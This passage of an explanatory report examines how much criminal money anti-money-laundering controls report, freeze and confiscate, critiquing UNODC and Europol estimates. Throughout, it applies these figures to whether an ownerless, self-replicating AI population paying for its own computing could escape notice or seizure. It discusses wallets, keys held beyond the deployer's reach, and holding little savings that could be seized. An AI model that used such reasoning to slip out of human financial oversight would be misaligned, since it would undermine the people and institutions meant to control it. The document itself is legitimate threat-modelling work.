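# How much criminal money escapes anti-money-laundering controls, and whether wealth would expose an AI population with no owner

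## What does it mean to detect criminal money?

Money laundering means disguising where criminal proceeds came from so that their holder can use them openly. Criminal proceeds are money or property gained from crime, whether or not it has been laundered. Nearly every country has laws that ban laundering and require banks and many other firms to check who their customers are, monitor what they do with their money and report anything suspicious to the authorities. These laws and checks are called anti-money-laundering (AML) controls, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for them.

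According to official figures, anti-money-laundering controls take very little money from criminals. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), estimates that states seize or freeze less than 1 per cent of illicit financial flows worldwide. European Union authorities confiscate less than 2 per cent of criminal proceeds, according to a working paper for justice ministers quoted in Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* (January 2026). But investigators who trace stolen cryptocurrency seem to do far better. Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, and by 12 November the US government and private firms had frozen more than $2.7 billion of it, according to the Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026).

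These numbers can all be right, because they measure different things. The UN and EU figures are shares of the estimated earnings of all criminals, and much of that money may never have come to anyone's attention. The Binance figure is a share of a single theft whose victim knew what was missing. The figures also count money at different stages, from provisional freezes to permanent confiscation. None of them measures how much criminal money somebody notices.

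### An AI population with no owner

An ownerless AI population consists of copies of AI systems that run, earn and spend without any person or organisation owning or controlling them. It would need to pay for the computers it runs on, so it would have to receive, hold and spend money, which states already monitor. If nearly all criminal money goes unnoticed, the population might too. But if states notice much of that money and fail to seize it, the authorities might know about the population and still be unable to stop it. The population's income need not come from crime, so the evidence on criminal money is only an analogy, though probably the closest one available.

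AI systems become a population through autonomous replication, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines as the ability to copy themselves, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels leading to this ability. At the first, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and can end the whole operation by switching the agent off. At the second, the agent's expected revenue E[R] at least matches its operating cost C, which covers computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Its host can still shut it down, however much money it has. At the third, the agent rents new machines and starts copies on them faster than anyone removes the old ones. At the fourth, it also revises its own strategies and code.

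Even a fourth-level agent may have something like an owner. Qu and colleagues describe copies that share one wallet with their developer, who can hinder them by withdrawing the funds. Qu and colleagues also expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet lets an agent trade without human approval, but an operator can still turn off the servers.

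An AI agent can end up without a known owner in several ways. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, mails them out and collects payment. It would keep running if the record of its owners disappeared. Owners might also hide on purpose, perhaps to avoid tax, or an agent might create further agents that nobody asked for. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that outlive the people who deployed them. Some of these agents keep their cryptographic keys in secure hardware, from which even the deployer cannot extract them. When an owner is only hiding, there is still a person for investigators to find.

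### From customer check to confiscation

AML controls are a sequence of steps for which different parties are responsible. The first step is customer identification, which the firm carries out. Before opening an account, a bank must establish that the customer is who they claim to be, a check often called "know your customer" (KYC). If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. Cryptocurrency exchanges and some businesses outside finance have similar duties under the international standards. FATF's *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (2025) observes that criminals tend to keep assets in the names of relatives, associates or shell companies, so a bank may complete the check and still have the wrong person on file.

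The same firm then monitors transactions. Typically, software flags payments that differ from what the firm would expect from that kind of customer, and staff decide which alerts to investigate. If they suspect crime, the firm sends the authorities a suspicious transaction report, known in the United States as a suspicious activity report. The firm does not have to prove a crime to file one.

Reports go to the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that analyses them. Its analysts can combine reports from several firms, each of which sees only part of the activity, and pass the serious cases to police or prosecutors. Since 2023, FATF's standards have also included a power to suspend a suspect transaction for a limited time while officials check whether there is a case for a longer block. In some countries the unit itself exercises this power.

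Police, prosecutors and specialised agencies investigate criminal money through tracing and attribution. Tracing means following funds from one account or blockchain address to the next. A blockchain is the shared public ledger on which most cryptocurrencies record payments. Attribution means linking an account or address to a named person or organisation. In the EU, national asset recovery offices do much of this work. *Directive (EU) 2024/1260 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives them access to bank account, property and beneficial ownership records, and sets an eight-hour deadline for answering urgent requests from one another. Member states had until 23 November 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1260*.

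Many investigations start without a bank report, for instance because a victim complains or the police arrest a dealer. But an arrest does not necessarily lead to the money. According to unofficial notes of a 2023 UN meeting on drug money, in CND Blog's *CND Thematic Discussions // Session 4*, a UNODC official said that assets are harder to seize than drugs because the people who control the assets keep well away from the trafficking, and because the assets are often in other countries, some of which have secrecy laws.

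The next step is freezing or seizure, in which the authorities temporarily block or take assets until a court decides who keeps them. Police usually need a court order, though FATF also wants countries to be able to act without one in urgent cases, subject to later review by a judge. Police generally block a bank account with the money still in it, but they try to move cryptocurrency into a government-controlled wallet. Private firms can sometimes freeze assets too. For example, the issuer of a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar, can usually disable tokens at a given address.

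Normally only a court can order confiscation, the permanent loss of the assets, and it most often does so after a conviction. FATF's standards now also require countries to allow confiscation without a conviction where prosecution is impossible or impractical. In some cases, courts may take lawful property of the same value instead of the proceeds themselves. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) reports that confiscated assets had typically been frozen for three to six years before confiscation.

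In the last stage, a court, a prosecutor or a special fund returns money to victims. When FATF (2025) released its guidance, it cited an American case in which a fund built from confiscated assets repaid more than 40,000 victims most of what they had lost. Some countries return seized property before the final judgment, and Europol noted that this money never enters the confiscation statistics. A low confiscation figure can therefore leave out some of the cases that went best for victims.

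### Five rates

At least five different rates could pass for "the share of criminal money that the authorities catch". Each divides some amount by the criminal proceeds of a period, and they differ in what they count:

- The reported share counts criminal money that a firm has covered in a suspicious transaction report.
- The traced share counts money whose path somebody has followed from one account or address to the next.
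- The attributed share counts money that somebody has linked to a named person or organisation.
- The frozen share counts money that an authority or a firm has provisionally blocked or taken.
- The confiscated share counts assets that a court has permanently removed.

Both headline figures belong at the bottom of this list. UNODC's "interception rate", quoted by UN News (2011), is a frozen share, and the EU figure is a confiscated share. The two shares can differ widely in a single case. On 12 November 2026, the Binance theft had a frozen share of over 40 per cent, but the court proceedings that decide who keeps the money had not yet begun.

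Money can also be traced without being attributed to anyone. In *Crypto's Dirty Money Problem*, Greytak and Burkhart (2026) stress that anyone may be able to see a payment on a blockchain while nobody knows who made it. The traced share of a cryptocurrency theft might therefore approach 100 per cent while the attributed share is near zero.

There is no settled answer to which of these rates "detected" refers to. In ordinary speech, money is detected when someone at a firm or an authority notices it and thinks it may be criminal. The reported share comes closest to that, although it misses money the police find themselves. It is also hard to measure, because reports are based on suspicion and much of the money in them may be innocent.

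Money also does not always pass through the stages in order. A stablecoin issuer can freeze an address before anyone knows who owns it, and a court that confiscates property of equal value may never learn where the original proceeds went. For a simple illustration, it is easier to ignore these complications and assume that the amount at each stage is part of the amount at the previous stage.

### What happens to 1,000 euros

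The sums below are invented, and they estimate nothing. In each of two imaginary countries, criminals earn 1,000 euros.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal proceeds | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Reported | €400 | €16 |
| Traced | €200 | €14 |
| Attributed | €80 | €13 |
| Frozen | €20 | €12 |
| Confiscated | €10 | €10 |

In country A, banks report 400 euros. Investigators have the staff to trace only half of that, and the other reports sit in a database. They can put a name to 80 euros; the rest of the trail ends at companies with no identifiable owner, or at foreign banks that do not reply. By the time a court issues an order, the suspects have spent or moved all but 20 euros. Some years later the court confiscates 10 euros and releases the other 10, because the prosecution could not prove a link to the crime. Multiplying the share that survives each step gives the result:

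0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.01

So the confiscated share is 1 per cent and the reported share is 40 per cent. Country B also confiscates 1 per cent, but its banks report only 1.6 per cent of the money, and its police and courts confiscate most of what the banks report. An outsider who knew only the confiscated share could not tell the two countries apart. Under the simple assumption made here, they could infer only that the reported share is at least 1 per cent.

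The two countries would need different reforms. Better monitoring by banks would do little for A, which already fails to follow up half of what its banks report, but improvement in B depends almost entirely on it. If an ownerless AI population's money drew the same attention as criminal money, the population would have a fair chance of appearing in someone's records in A, even if no one acted on them, but would probably go unnoticed in B.

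### Flow and stock

The denominator in all five rates is usually a flow, meaning the proceeds that criminals earn over a period such as a year. A stock is the wealth they hold at one moment. Suppose a group earns 1,000 euros a year, spends 700 and saves 300. After ten years, leaving aside any return on its savings, it has earned 10,000 euros and holds 3,000. If a court then confiscates 1,500 euros, the group loses 50 per cent of its wealth, an amount equal to 150 per cent of that year's proceeds or 15 per cent of all ten years' proceeds.

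Because final judgments take so long, this year's confiscations mostly concern crimes from several years ago. If criminal proceeds have grown since then, dividing confiscations by this year's proceeds makes the courts look less effective than they were.

The official figures of 1 or 2 per cent compare what the authorities take in a year with what criminals earn in a year. They leave out the wealth criminals already hold, so they also do not show the yearly risk that a fortune will be seized. Money that criminals spend within a week is exposed to the controls only briefly, while savings remain exposed year after year. A fortune with a constant 1 per cent risk of seizure each year would have about a 90 per cent chance of escaping seizure for ten years and a 60 per cent chance of escaping it for fifty.

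An AI population with no owner could have a large flow of money but a small stock. If it spent nearly all its revenue on computing, it would make many payments that someone might notice but hold little that anyone could seize. However, Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to keep some reserves for bad periods and to save up before paying for new copies. Those savings would be a stock, exposed for as long as the population held them.

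## Where do the figures of under 1 per cent and about 2 per cent come from?

The figure of under 1 per cent for the world comes from UNODC's 2011 study, and the figures of 1 and 2 per cent for the European Union come from two reports by Europol, the EU's police agency. In each case researchers divided the total that the authorities had taken from criminals in a year by an estimate of what criminals had earned or laundered. The seizure totals have large gaps because many countries keep no central record. The estimates of criminal earnings are even less reliable, because nobody can observe most of the earnings and many of the estimates build on one another.

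### The world: 3.1 billion dollars out of 1.6 trillion

UNODC took its count of seizures from the US State Department's annual reports on drugs and money laundering, together with the accounts of two American government funds that receive forfeited assets. It found 3.1 billion dollars of seizures connected with money laundering, in 38 of the 62 countries it examined, for 2010 or the latest year available. It compared this with its best estimate of the money laundered worldwide in 2009, which was 1.6 trillion dollars, with a range of 1.2 to 2.3 trillion:

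3.1 billion ÷ 1,600 billion = 0.19 per cent

Dividing by the two ends of the range gives 0.26 and 0.13 per cent. The key findings put the rate at "probably around 0.2%", but UNODC's director wrote in the preface only that it was less than 1 per cent, which is the figure people usually repeat. That figure is correct, but it would also fit a seizure rate almost five times UNODC's estimate.

More than 80 per cent of the 3.1 billion dollars came from North America. That leaves at most about 620 million dollars for everywhere else, which is almost certainly too little. Europol later estimated that EU countries alone froze an average of 2.4 billion euros a year between 2010 and 2014. Replacing UNODC's amount for the rest of the world with Europol's amount for the EU, at the exchange rates of the time, would raise the global rate to between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent. This calculation counts no seizures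 in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

The 3.1 billion also combines confiscated money with money that was probably only frozen, so the 0.19 per cent doesn't measure either share alone. Assets normally reach an American forfeiture fund after the owner has permanently lost them, but many of the seizures elsewhere were probably provisional. At one point UNODC writes that less than 1 per cent of laundered money is "detected", although it counted only money that the authorities took.

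For comparison, UNODC estimates that the authorities seize more than 20 per cent of the illicit opiates produced in the world and more than 40 per cent of the cocaine. It asks whether launderers are that much cleverer than traffickers, and concludes that the laws are mostly adequate but a number of countries apply them badly. Some of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that cocaine is illegal wherever the police find it, whereas criminal money looks like any other money, so the police have to show where it came from. The comparison is probably better evidence that criminal money is hard to seize than that launderers are skilful.

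### Where the 1.6 trillion dollars comes from

Nobody measured the 1.6 trillion dollars. UNODC averaged four earlier estimates of laundering, each expressed as a share of world GDP.

| Estimate | Money laundered, % of world GDP |
|---|---|
| FATF's method from the late 1980s, with newer drug data | 2.4 |
| Six rich countries, scaled up to the world | 2.5 |
| Baker, for a non-governmental organisation | 3.6 |
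| Studies by ten academic authors | 2.5 |
| Average | 2.7 |

World GDP in 2009 was about 58 trillion dollars, and 2.7 per cent of that is 1.6 trillion.

For its original figure, FATF started with an estimated 124 billion dollars of drug sales in the United States and Europe and judged that 85 billion of this was available for laundering. It then assumed that drugs brought in a quarter of all criminal proceeds, and multiplied the 85 billion by four to get 340 billion dollars, or about 2 per cent of world GDP at the time.

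The estimates for the six rich countries take more work but still depend on rough multipliers. For Germany, assessors began with the losses from theft and robbery in police statistics and an insurance industry figure for fraud. They multiplied these by 2.5 to allow for unreported crimes, then added 8.8 billion euros for drugs and 25 billion for tax evasion. The total was 57 billion euros, or 32 billion without the tax evasion. Australia's estimated criminal proceeds fell from 2.8 per cent of GDP in 1998 to 1.5 per cent in 2003, mainly because of a revised estimate for fraud.

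Italy raises the average for the six countries to about 2.5 per cent of GDP, from between 1.6 and 2.0 per cent for the other five. One estimate put the income of organised crime in Italy at almost 9 per cent of GDP, which UNODC itself doubts is realistic.

The estimates in the academic studies range from 1.3 to 9.5 per cent of world GDP and average 3.6 per cent. UNODC calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.4 per cent around this average. The interval is meaningful only if the studies are independent attempts to measure the same thing, and they are not. For example, the average includes an estimate by the criminologist John Walker that uses the economist Friedrich Schneider's work on the shadow economy, and it also includes Schneider's own estimates. Walker also helped to write the UNODC study.

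The academic studies and the six-country estimate also measure criminal proceeds, so UNODC multiplied them by 70 per cent to estimate laundering before including them in the average. That ratio comes partly from FATF's judgement about drug money in the 1980s (85 billion out of 124 billion, or 69 per cent) and partly from a few Australian, Dutch and American estimates. UNODC describes this sample as very small and biased. So at least two of the four numbers in the table, and probably three, rely on FATF's old assumption. Baker's number differs because it includes false invoicing and other ways of avoiding tax and customs duties.

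UNODC's result falls within an even better-known range. In 1998 Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told a FATF meeting that 2 to 5 per cent of world GDP "would probably be a consensus range" for money laundering. He added that the IMF could not guarantee the accuracy of its figures, and UNODC notes that nobody has documented how the IMF arrived at the range. FATF tried to produce a properly documented estimate between 1996 and 2000, but gave up for lack of data. The agreement between UNODC and the IMF is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

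What is counted matters about as much as the quality of the data. The seized share falls from 0.19 to 0.15 per cent if the denominator is all criminal proceeds, which UNODC puts at 2.1 trillion dollars. It rises to 0.53 per cent if the denominator is only the laundered proceeds of transnational organised crime, 580 billion dollars. Including tax evasion makes an even larger difference. In American estimates for 2000, criminal income was 224 billion dollars without tax evasion and 779 billion with it.

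### The European Union: 2.4 billion euros frozen and 1.2 billion confiscated

The first European figures come from Europol's survey *Does crime still pay?* (2016). Europol asked member states' asset recovery offices for the value of the assets their countries froze and confiscated each year from 2010 to 2014. Twenty-one offices supplied figures on freezing, but only 15 could supply them on confiscation, often because local courts do not send their final orders to any central office.

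To get from these replies to a European total, Europol compared the average amount per office with the average GDP of the countries that answered. Frozen assets came to 0.018 per cent of GDP and confiscated assets to 0.009 per cent. Applied to the whole EU economy, those ratios gave 2.4 billion euros frozen and 1.2 billion confiscated a year. For the denominator, Europol used an estimate by Transcrime, an Italian research centre, that illicit markets in the EU generate about 110 billion euros a year, or 0.9 per cent of the EU's GDP in 2010:

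2.4 billion ÷ 110 billion = 2.2 per cent frozen

1.2 billion ÷ 110 billion = 1.1 per cent confiscated

The data don't support Europol's conclusion that 98.9 per cent of criminal profits "remain at the disposal of criminals". The 110 billion euros is what illicit markets generate, and dealers have to spend part of that on supplies, transport and helpers, so even a perfect system could not confiscate all of it. The confiscated total also leaves out early repayments to victims.

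Europol also infers that about half of frozen assets are eventually confiscated, by comparing 1.2 billion confiscated with 2.4 billion frozen. The true share could easily be a third or two thirds, because the two amounts come from different sets of offices and most assets confiscated in a given year were frozen several years before. Nobody tracked a group of frozen assets to see what became of them.

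### The office that Europol left out

Europol left out the offices that reported the highest and lowest amounts before calculating its averages. This is a common way to keep one unusual value from distorting the picture of a typical office, but it gives a poor estimate of the total when one office accounts for most of the money, as it did here. The table below compares the highest office in each year with all the others. Europol published averages rather than sums, so the total for the other offices is each average multiplied by the number of offices it covers, plus the lowest value.

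| Year | Frozen: highest office | Frozen: all others | Confiscated: highest office | Confiscated: all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | €9.1bn | €1.0bn | €1.6bn | €0.3bn |
| 2011 | €6.9bn | €1.4bn | €1.9bn | €0.5bn |
| 2012 | €4.8bn | €2.2bn | €2.2bn | €0.4bn |
| 2013 | €4.4bn | €2.0bn | €4.0bn | €0.6bn |
| 2014 | €7.4bn | €1.2bn | €1.5bn | €0.2bn |

In every year, a single office reported at least two thirds of all the frozen assets and about 80 per cent or more of the confiscated ones. These largest reports alone average 6.5 billion euros frozen and 2.2 billion confiscated a year, or 5.9 and 2.0 per cent of Transcrime's 110 billion. Adding the other offices' reports raises the averages to 8.1 billion frozen (7.4 per cent) and 2.6 billion confiscated (2.4 per cent). If Europol had simply added up the offices' replies, the published rates would have been more than three times as high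 for freezing and more than twice as high for confiscation.

Europol had some reason to be careful with the large numbers. It explains that some offices reported stocks when the survey needed yearly flows. If the office with the highest figure did this, the same frozen villa or bank account may be counted in all five years. The survey does not identify that office, and it may be in a different country each year. A single enormous case could also explain some of the high figures. The rates of 7.4 and 2.4 per cent therefore show how much depends on one decision about method, but they are not better estimates than Europol's. Adding the 9.1 billion euros that one office reported for 2010 to the American and European amounts would also raise UNODC's global figure from 0.19 per cent to about 1 per cent.

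### Why the European rate is eleven times the global one

UNODC's 0.19 per cent and Europol's 2.2 per cent both concern money that the authorities took at least provisionally, yet Europol's figure is more than eleven times UNODC's. Europol divides by all criminal proceeds, while UNODC divides only by the part that criminals launder. Total proceeds are larger than the laundered part, so dividing by them makes Europol's percentage smaller. Europol mentions the different denominators in a footnote, but wrongly gives them as the reason why its percentages are higher.

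The gap has two causes, and each accounts for a factor of about three. The first is that Europol counted frozen money worth 0.018 per cent of the EU's GDP, more than three times the 0.005 per cent of world GDP in UNODC's data. Some of that difference may reflect better enforcement in Europe, but much of it must come from the missing data in UNODC's count. The second cause is that Transcrime's estimate of criminal earnings is far lower, at 0.9 per cent of GDP, while UNODC puts laundering at 2.7 per cent of GDP and all criminal proceeds at 3.6 per cent.

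Four of the six rich countries in UNODC's study were EU members, so its average for the six, 2.5 per cent of GDP, is a fair alternative to Transcrime's estimate of criminal income in the EU. With that average, the same assets in Europol's seizure data would give a frozen share of 0.7 per cent and a confiscated share of 0.4 per cent. The two estimates probably differ partly because Transcrime added up illicit markets, while the national estimates cover more kinds of theft and fraud.

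### Newer counts

The next European count is in Europol's *European Financial and Economic Crime Threat Assessment 2023* (2023). From information supplied by 24 member states, Europol estimates that the authorities seized at least 4.1 billion euros a year on average in 2020 and 2021, or about 8.2 billion over the two years. It compares this with recent estimates for nine criminal markets, which together earn between 92 and 188 billion euros a year:

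4.1 billion ÷ 188 billion = 2.2 per cent

4.1 billion ÷ 92 billion = 4.5 per cent

Europol nevertheless concludes that the share is below 2 per cent. It reasons that even 188 billion euros must be too low, because the police seized almost 900 million euros in one large operation. For 4.1 billion to be less than 2 per cent, criminals would have to earn more than 205 billion a year, which is quite plausible because it is only 9 per cent above the top of the range. But the large operation is weak evidence for this, since a big seizure suggests that there is a lot of criminal money and also shows that the police can sometimes take a lot of it. The report contains no calculation that gives a figure below 2 per cent, so the figure rests on Europol's judgement that the estimates of criminal income are too low.

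This judgement concerned seized assets, many of which their owners may get back. By January 2026, the working paper for EU justice ministers that Agence Europe quoted gave less than 2 per cent as the share that authorities confiscate. The paper probably took its number from Europol, in which case a figure for seized assets became a figure for confiscated ones. Europol had earlier assumed that half of seized assets are eventually confiscated, which would put the confiscated share closer to 1 per cent. The European Commission was still using 1 per cent in its report on the EU's 2014 confiscation law, according to Agence Europe's *Commission reiterates that only 1% of criminal groups' assets are confiscated*.

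Europol also reports that seizures almost doubled, from 2.4 billion euros a year in 2010–2014 to 4.1 billion in 2020–2021. This increase too may result from the method. The 2.4 billion is an extrapolation that leaves out the member state with the highest reported amount, while the 4.1 billion appears to be a sum of what the member states reported. The equivalent sum for the earlier period is 8.1 billion, which would mean seizures fell by about half. Neither trend is reliable, because some of the earlier amounts were stocks of seized assets rather than yearly flows.

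Estimates of what European criminals earn also vary. When EU negotiators agreed on new confiscation rules in December 2023, EUbusiness' *EU agrees tougher rules on freezing and confiscating criminal assets* (2023) cited Europol data that put criminal revenues at no less than 139 billion euros a year. That is almost exactly the midpoint of the 92 to 188 billion range, and the seized share for 2020 and 2021 would then be 2.9 per cent.

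The Belgian state and other public bodies received about 95 million euros of criminal assets in 2025, up from 66.9 million in 2024 and 39.6 million in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Record quantity of criminal assets seized in 2025*. Belgium's GDP is a little over 600 billion euros, so the 2025 amount was about 0.015 per cent of it, compared with Europol's European average of 0.009 per cent a decade earlier. If Belgian criminals earn 0.9 per cent of GDP, as Transcrime estimated for the EU as a whole, the 2025 amount was between 1.5 and 2 per cent of their proceeds.

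The Belgian Federal Police seized 195 million euros in the same year, slightly less than in 2024. The Brussels Times' *Tackling crime in Belgium* adds that this total excludes plea bargains, the market value of illegal goods and everything that other authorities recovered. The amount handed over to the state rose by more than 40 per cent over the same period, so a government could truthfully report either a rise or a fall.

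Large operations make yearly totals even more erratic. In May 2026, Europol ran a week-long asset-tracing operation with police and other agencies from 31 countries. *Project A.S.S.E.T* (Riehle, 2026) describes it as the third and most successful of its kind. A successful week like this can raise a year's seizures even if criminals' earnings and banks' monitoring haven't changed.

Since 2011 the United Nations has shifted from estimating global totals to measuring flows country by country. UNODC's *Crime-related illicit financial flows*, from December 2023, collects pilot estimates of the illicit money crossing individual countries' borders. Drug trafficking brought an average of 12.1 billion dollars a year into Mexico between 2015 and 2018, about as much as the country earned from agricultural exports. For Colombia, estimates of yearly income from cocaine trafficking range from 1.2 to 8.6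 billion dollars. The top of that range is about seven times the bottom, even though it covers a single drug in one of the most closely studied countries. UNODC states that the pilots do not allow a global analysis, and it offers no replacement for the 1.6 trillion dollar figure.

### "Mythical numbers"

Europol acknowledges that many estimates of criminal proceeds are "mythical numbers", a phrase it takes from a 1984 article by the economist Peter Reuter. People quote such numbers because others have quoted them, although the methods behind them are unclear. Reuter took part in FATF's failed attempt to produce a documented estimate. In a later book, he and the economist Edwin Truman reviewed the main methods and concluded that none gave more than "an indicative order of magnitude", as quoted by UNODC. They still thought such figures could show that laundering is large enough to deserve attention.

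A rough check suggests that the objection is serious. According to a consulting firm's estimate in UNODC's study, banks and other wealth managers looked after 111.5 trillion dollars worldwide in 2009. If criminals laundered 1.6 trillion a year, lost almost none of it and saved it all, they would own 16 trillion after ten years, about a seventh of that amount. This is possible, but it would make criminals some of the world's most important investors. It seems more likely that they spend most of what they launder, or that 1.6 trillion is too high, or both.

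Despite the uncertainty, Pol (2020) argues in *Anti-money laundering* that AML policy has an impact of less than 0.1 per cent on criminal finances and may be the least effective policy in the world. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's estimates that AML policy helps the authorities intercept about 3 billion dollars of the 3 trillion that criminals generate each year, and costs banks and other businesses more than 300 billion dollars, over a hundred times the amount recovered.

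Pol admits that the data are poorly validated, that the methods are inconsistent and that the findings "cannot be definitive". Pol made much the same admission about an earlier version of the argument in *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018). The 3 billion dollars looks low as a count of everything the authorities take, since Europol found at least 4.1 billion euros a year in the EU alone, but Pol is asking only how much of the interception is due to AML policy. Police also find money by arresting people and searching their homes, and would go on doing so if banks stopped filing reports.

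The comparison of costs with recoveries is fairly robust. The two would be equal only if both estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, with costs too high and recoveries too low. But the comparison leaves out any crime that the controls prevent. Pol accepts that the original purpose of the policy was to reduce serious crime, and that recovering money was only a means to it. If the controls made fraud or trafficking much less attractive, they could be worth 300 billion dollars even if nobody confiscated anything. Pol complains that governments have never set measurable targets for reducing crime, so they cannot show that the controls do so. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, are more cautious but reach a similar view. They find the system as a whole complicated, expensive and apparently "far from effective", while stressing that its effects are hard to measure.

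### How wrong would the figures have to be?

Given the problems above, the published shares could realistically be wrong by a factor of five or ten. The error could be in the amount the authorities report taking, the estimate of what criminals earn, or both. If the authorities take three times as much as they report and criminals earn a third of the usual estimate, the true share is nine times the published one. The table applies errors of this size to the main figures.

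| Share of proceeds (or of laundered money, for the world) | Ten times lower | Five times lower | As calculated | Five times higher | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, seized | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.19% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| EU 2010–2014, frozen | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 11% | 22% |
| EU 2010–2014, confiscated | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.5% | 11% |
| EU 2010–2014, frozen, with highest office | 0.7% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 37% | 74% |
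| EU 2010–2014, confiscated, with highest office | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 12% | 24% |
| EU 2020–2021, seized, smallest denominator | 0.4% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 22% | 45% |

In every case in the table, courts permanently take only a small part of what criminals earn. Even if the office with the highest figure is included and the true rate is ten times the estimate, more than three quarters of the proceeds escape confiscation. Courts would be taking half only if the true rate were 45 times the one Europol published.

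The data rule out widespread freezing less firmly than they rule out widespread confiscation. In most versions of the calculation, the authorities freeze well under half of the money. They would be freezing 74 per cent if the highest office's reports were true yearly amounts and the rest of the calculation was ten times too low, but this is very unlikely because it needs several large errors in the same direction.

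UNODC's contrast between money and drugs holds for the world as a whole. Even if the seized share of criminal money were ten times the estimate, it would be below 2 per cent, compared with more than 20 per cent for opiates. The contrast may not hold in Europe, where an error of that size could raise the frozen share to 22 per cent or more. Much smaller errors would undermine two other claims. Europe's apparent lead over the rest of the world shrinks to a factor of about three when both use the same estimate of criminal earnings, and gaps in UNODC's count could explain all of the remaining difference. The near doubling of European seizures disappears if a single office is treated differently.

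These figures still give only a minimum for the share of criminal money that somebody notices. If the 1 per cent figure were ten times too low, that minimum would be about 10 per cent. If the income of an AI population with no owner were treated like criminal money, courts would probably take little of it in any one year, whether or not anyone had noticed it.

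## How much is noticed but never taken?

Banks and governments notice more criminal money than they take, possibly many times more. Seizure totals give only a minimum for the amount noticed, so estimating the difference requires other evidence, such as what happens to reports after banks file them, or leaked records of hidden accounts.

### What becomes of suspicious transaction reports

Europol's 2017 study *From suspicion to action* found that EU authorities further investigated only about 10 per cent of the suspicious transaction reports they received, a share that had not changed since 2006. Many of the rest must concern innocent customers, and some become useful years later, when a name turns up in another case. Others may involve criminal money that got away, but nobody checked most of them, so the number is unknown.

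The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* follows the process from an earlier point. It is a survey of 19 large American banks by their own lobby group. In 2017 the banks' staff reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of these reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that median held for all the reports, the numbers would be:

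16,000,000 alerts → 640,000 reports → about 26,000 inquiries

The banks were spending about 2.4 billion dollars a year on these controls and had an interest in showing that much of it was wasted. A bigger problem is that the police can read a report in the government's database without contacting the bank, so the number of inquiries banks receive understates how many reports were used.

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit, gives the share of investigations that used reports, but not the share of reports that anyone used. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, searched the database in 94 per cent of their cases, but they could search it in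 every case and still leave nearly all the reports unread.

FBI figures give a very rough minimum for how many suspicious activity reports are used. In the five FBI programmes that FinCEN covers, people under investigation appeared in about 20,000 of the year's reports, or 0.4 per cent of the total. The share for all authorities must be higher, since 464 agencies can search the database.

Even if investigators use few reports, those reports may cover a lot of money. In the 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards for good use of its data, investigators reviewed 16,172 reports and seized 1.1 billion dollars. Routine work brings in much less. According to the IRS, teams that meet regularly to read reports in all 94 federal judicial districts seized 385.4 million dollars over three years. Firms filed 14.1 million suspicious activity reports in that time, so the teams seized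 about 27 dollars per report filed. They also passed leads to other agencies, whose seizures may not be in the total.

The American government has had trouble finding out how useful the reports are. In *Bank Secrecy Act*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Justice Department improve how it collects data on them. GAO later found that law enforcement agencies accessed only a small percentage of another kind of report, which banks must file on cash transactions above 10,000 dollars even if they suspect nothing. The threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about 72,880 dollars in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation.

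British firms sent 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). About 85 per cent came from banks, according to the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports Annual Report*. A firm that suspects a transaction before carrying it out can ask the authorities for consent, which protects it from prosecution if the money turns out to be criminal. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) counts 57,666 such requests, which led the authorities to block or take a record 382.6 million pounds.

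That is about 0.4 per cent of the 100 billion pounds that may be laundered through the UK and its companies each year. The Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025) gives this figure, which British intelligence analysts consider a "realistic possibility". The comparison is loose, because money can pass through a British company without entering a British bank.

Investigators who enter seized assets in a national database can tick a box if a suspicious activity report helped them. The Home Office found that in the year to March 2023, they had ticked it for 36 per cent of the value of assets frozen or seized, and for 18 per cent of the value of confiscation and forfeiture orders. Both percentages are minimums, because an investigator may not know that a tip came from a bank's report, or may have forgotten by the time a court makes its order several years later.

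### Why missed cases are harder to count

Anyone who investigates a report thoroughly can find out whether it was a false alarm. But nobody investigates a payment that nobody suspected, so missed cases don't appear in any file. Statisticians use separate measures for the two kinds of error:

precision = correct reports ÷ all reports

recall = correct reports ÷ all criminal cases

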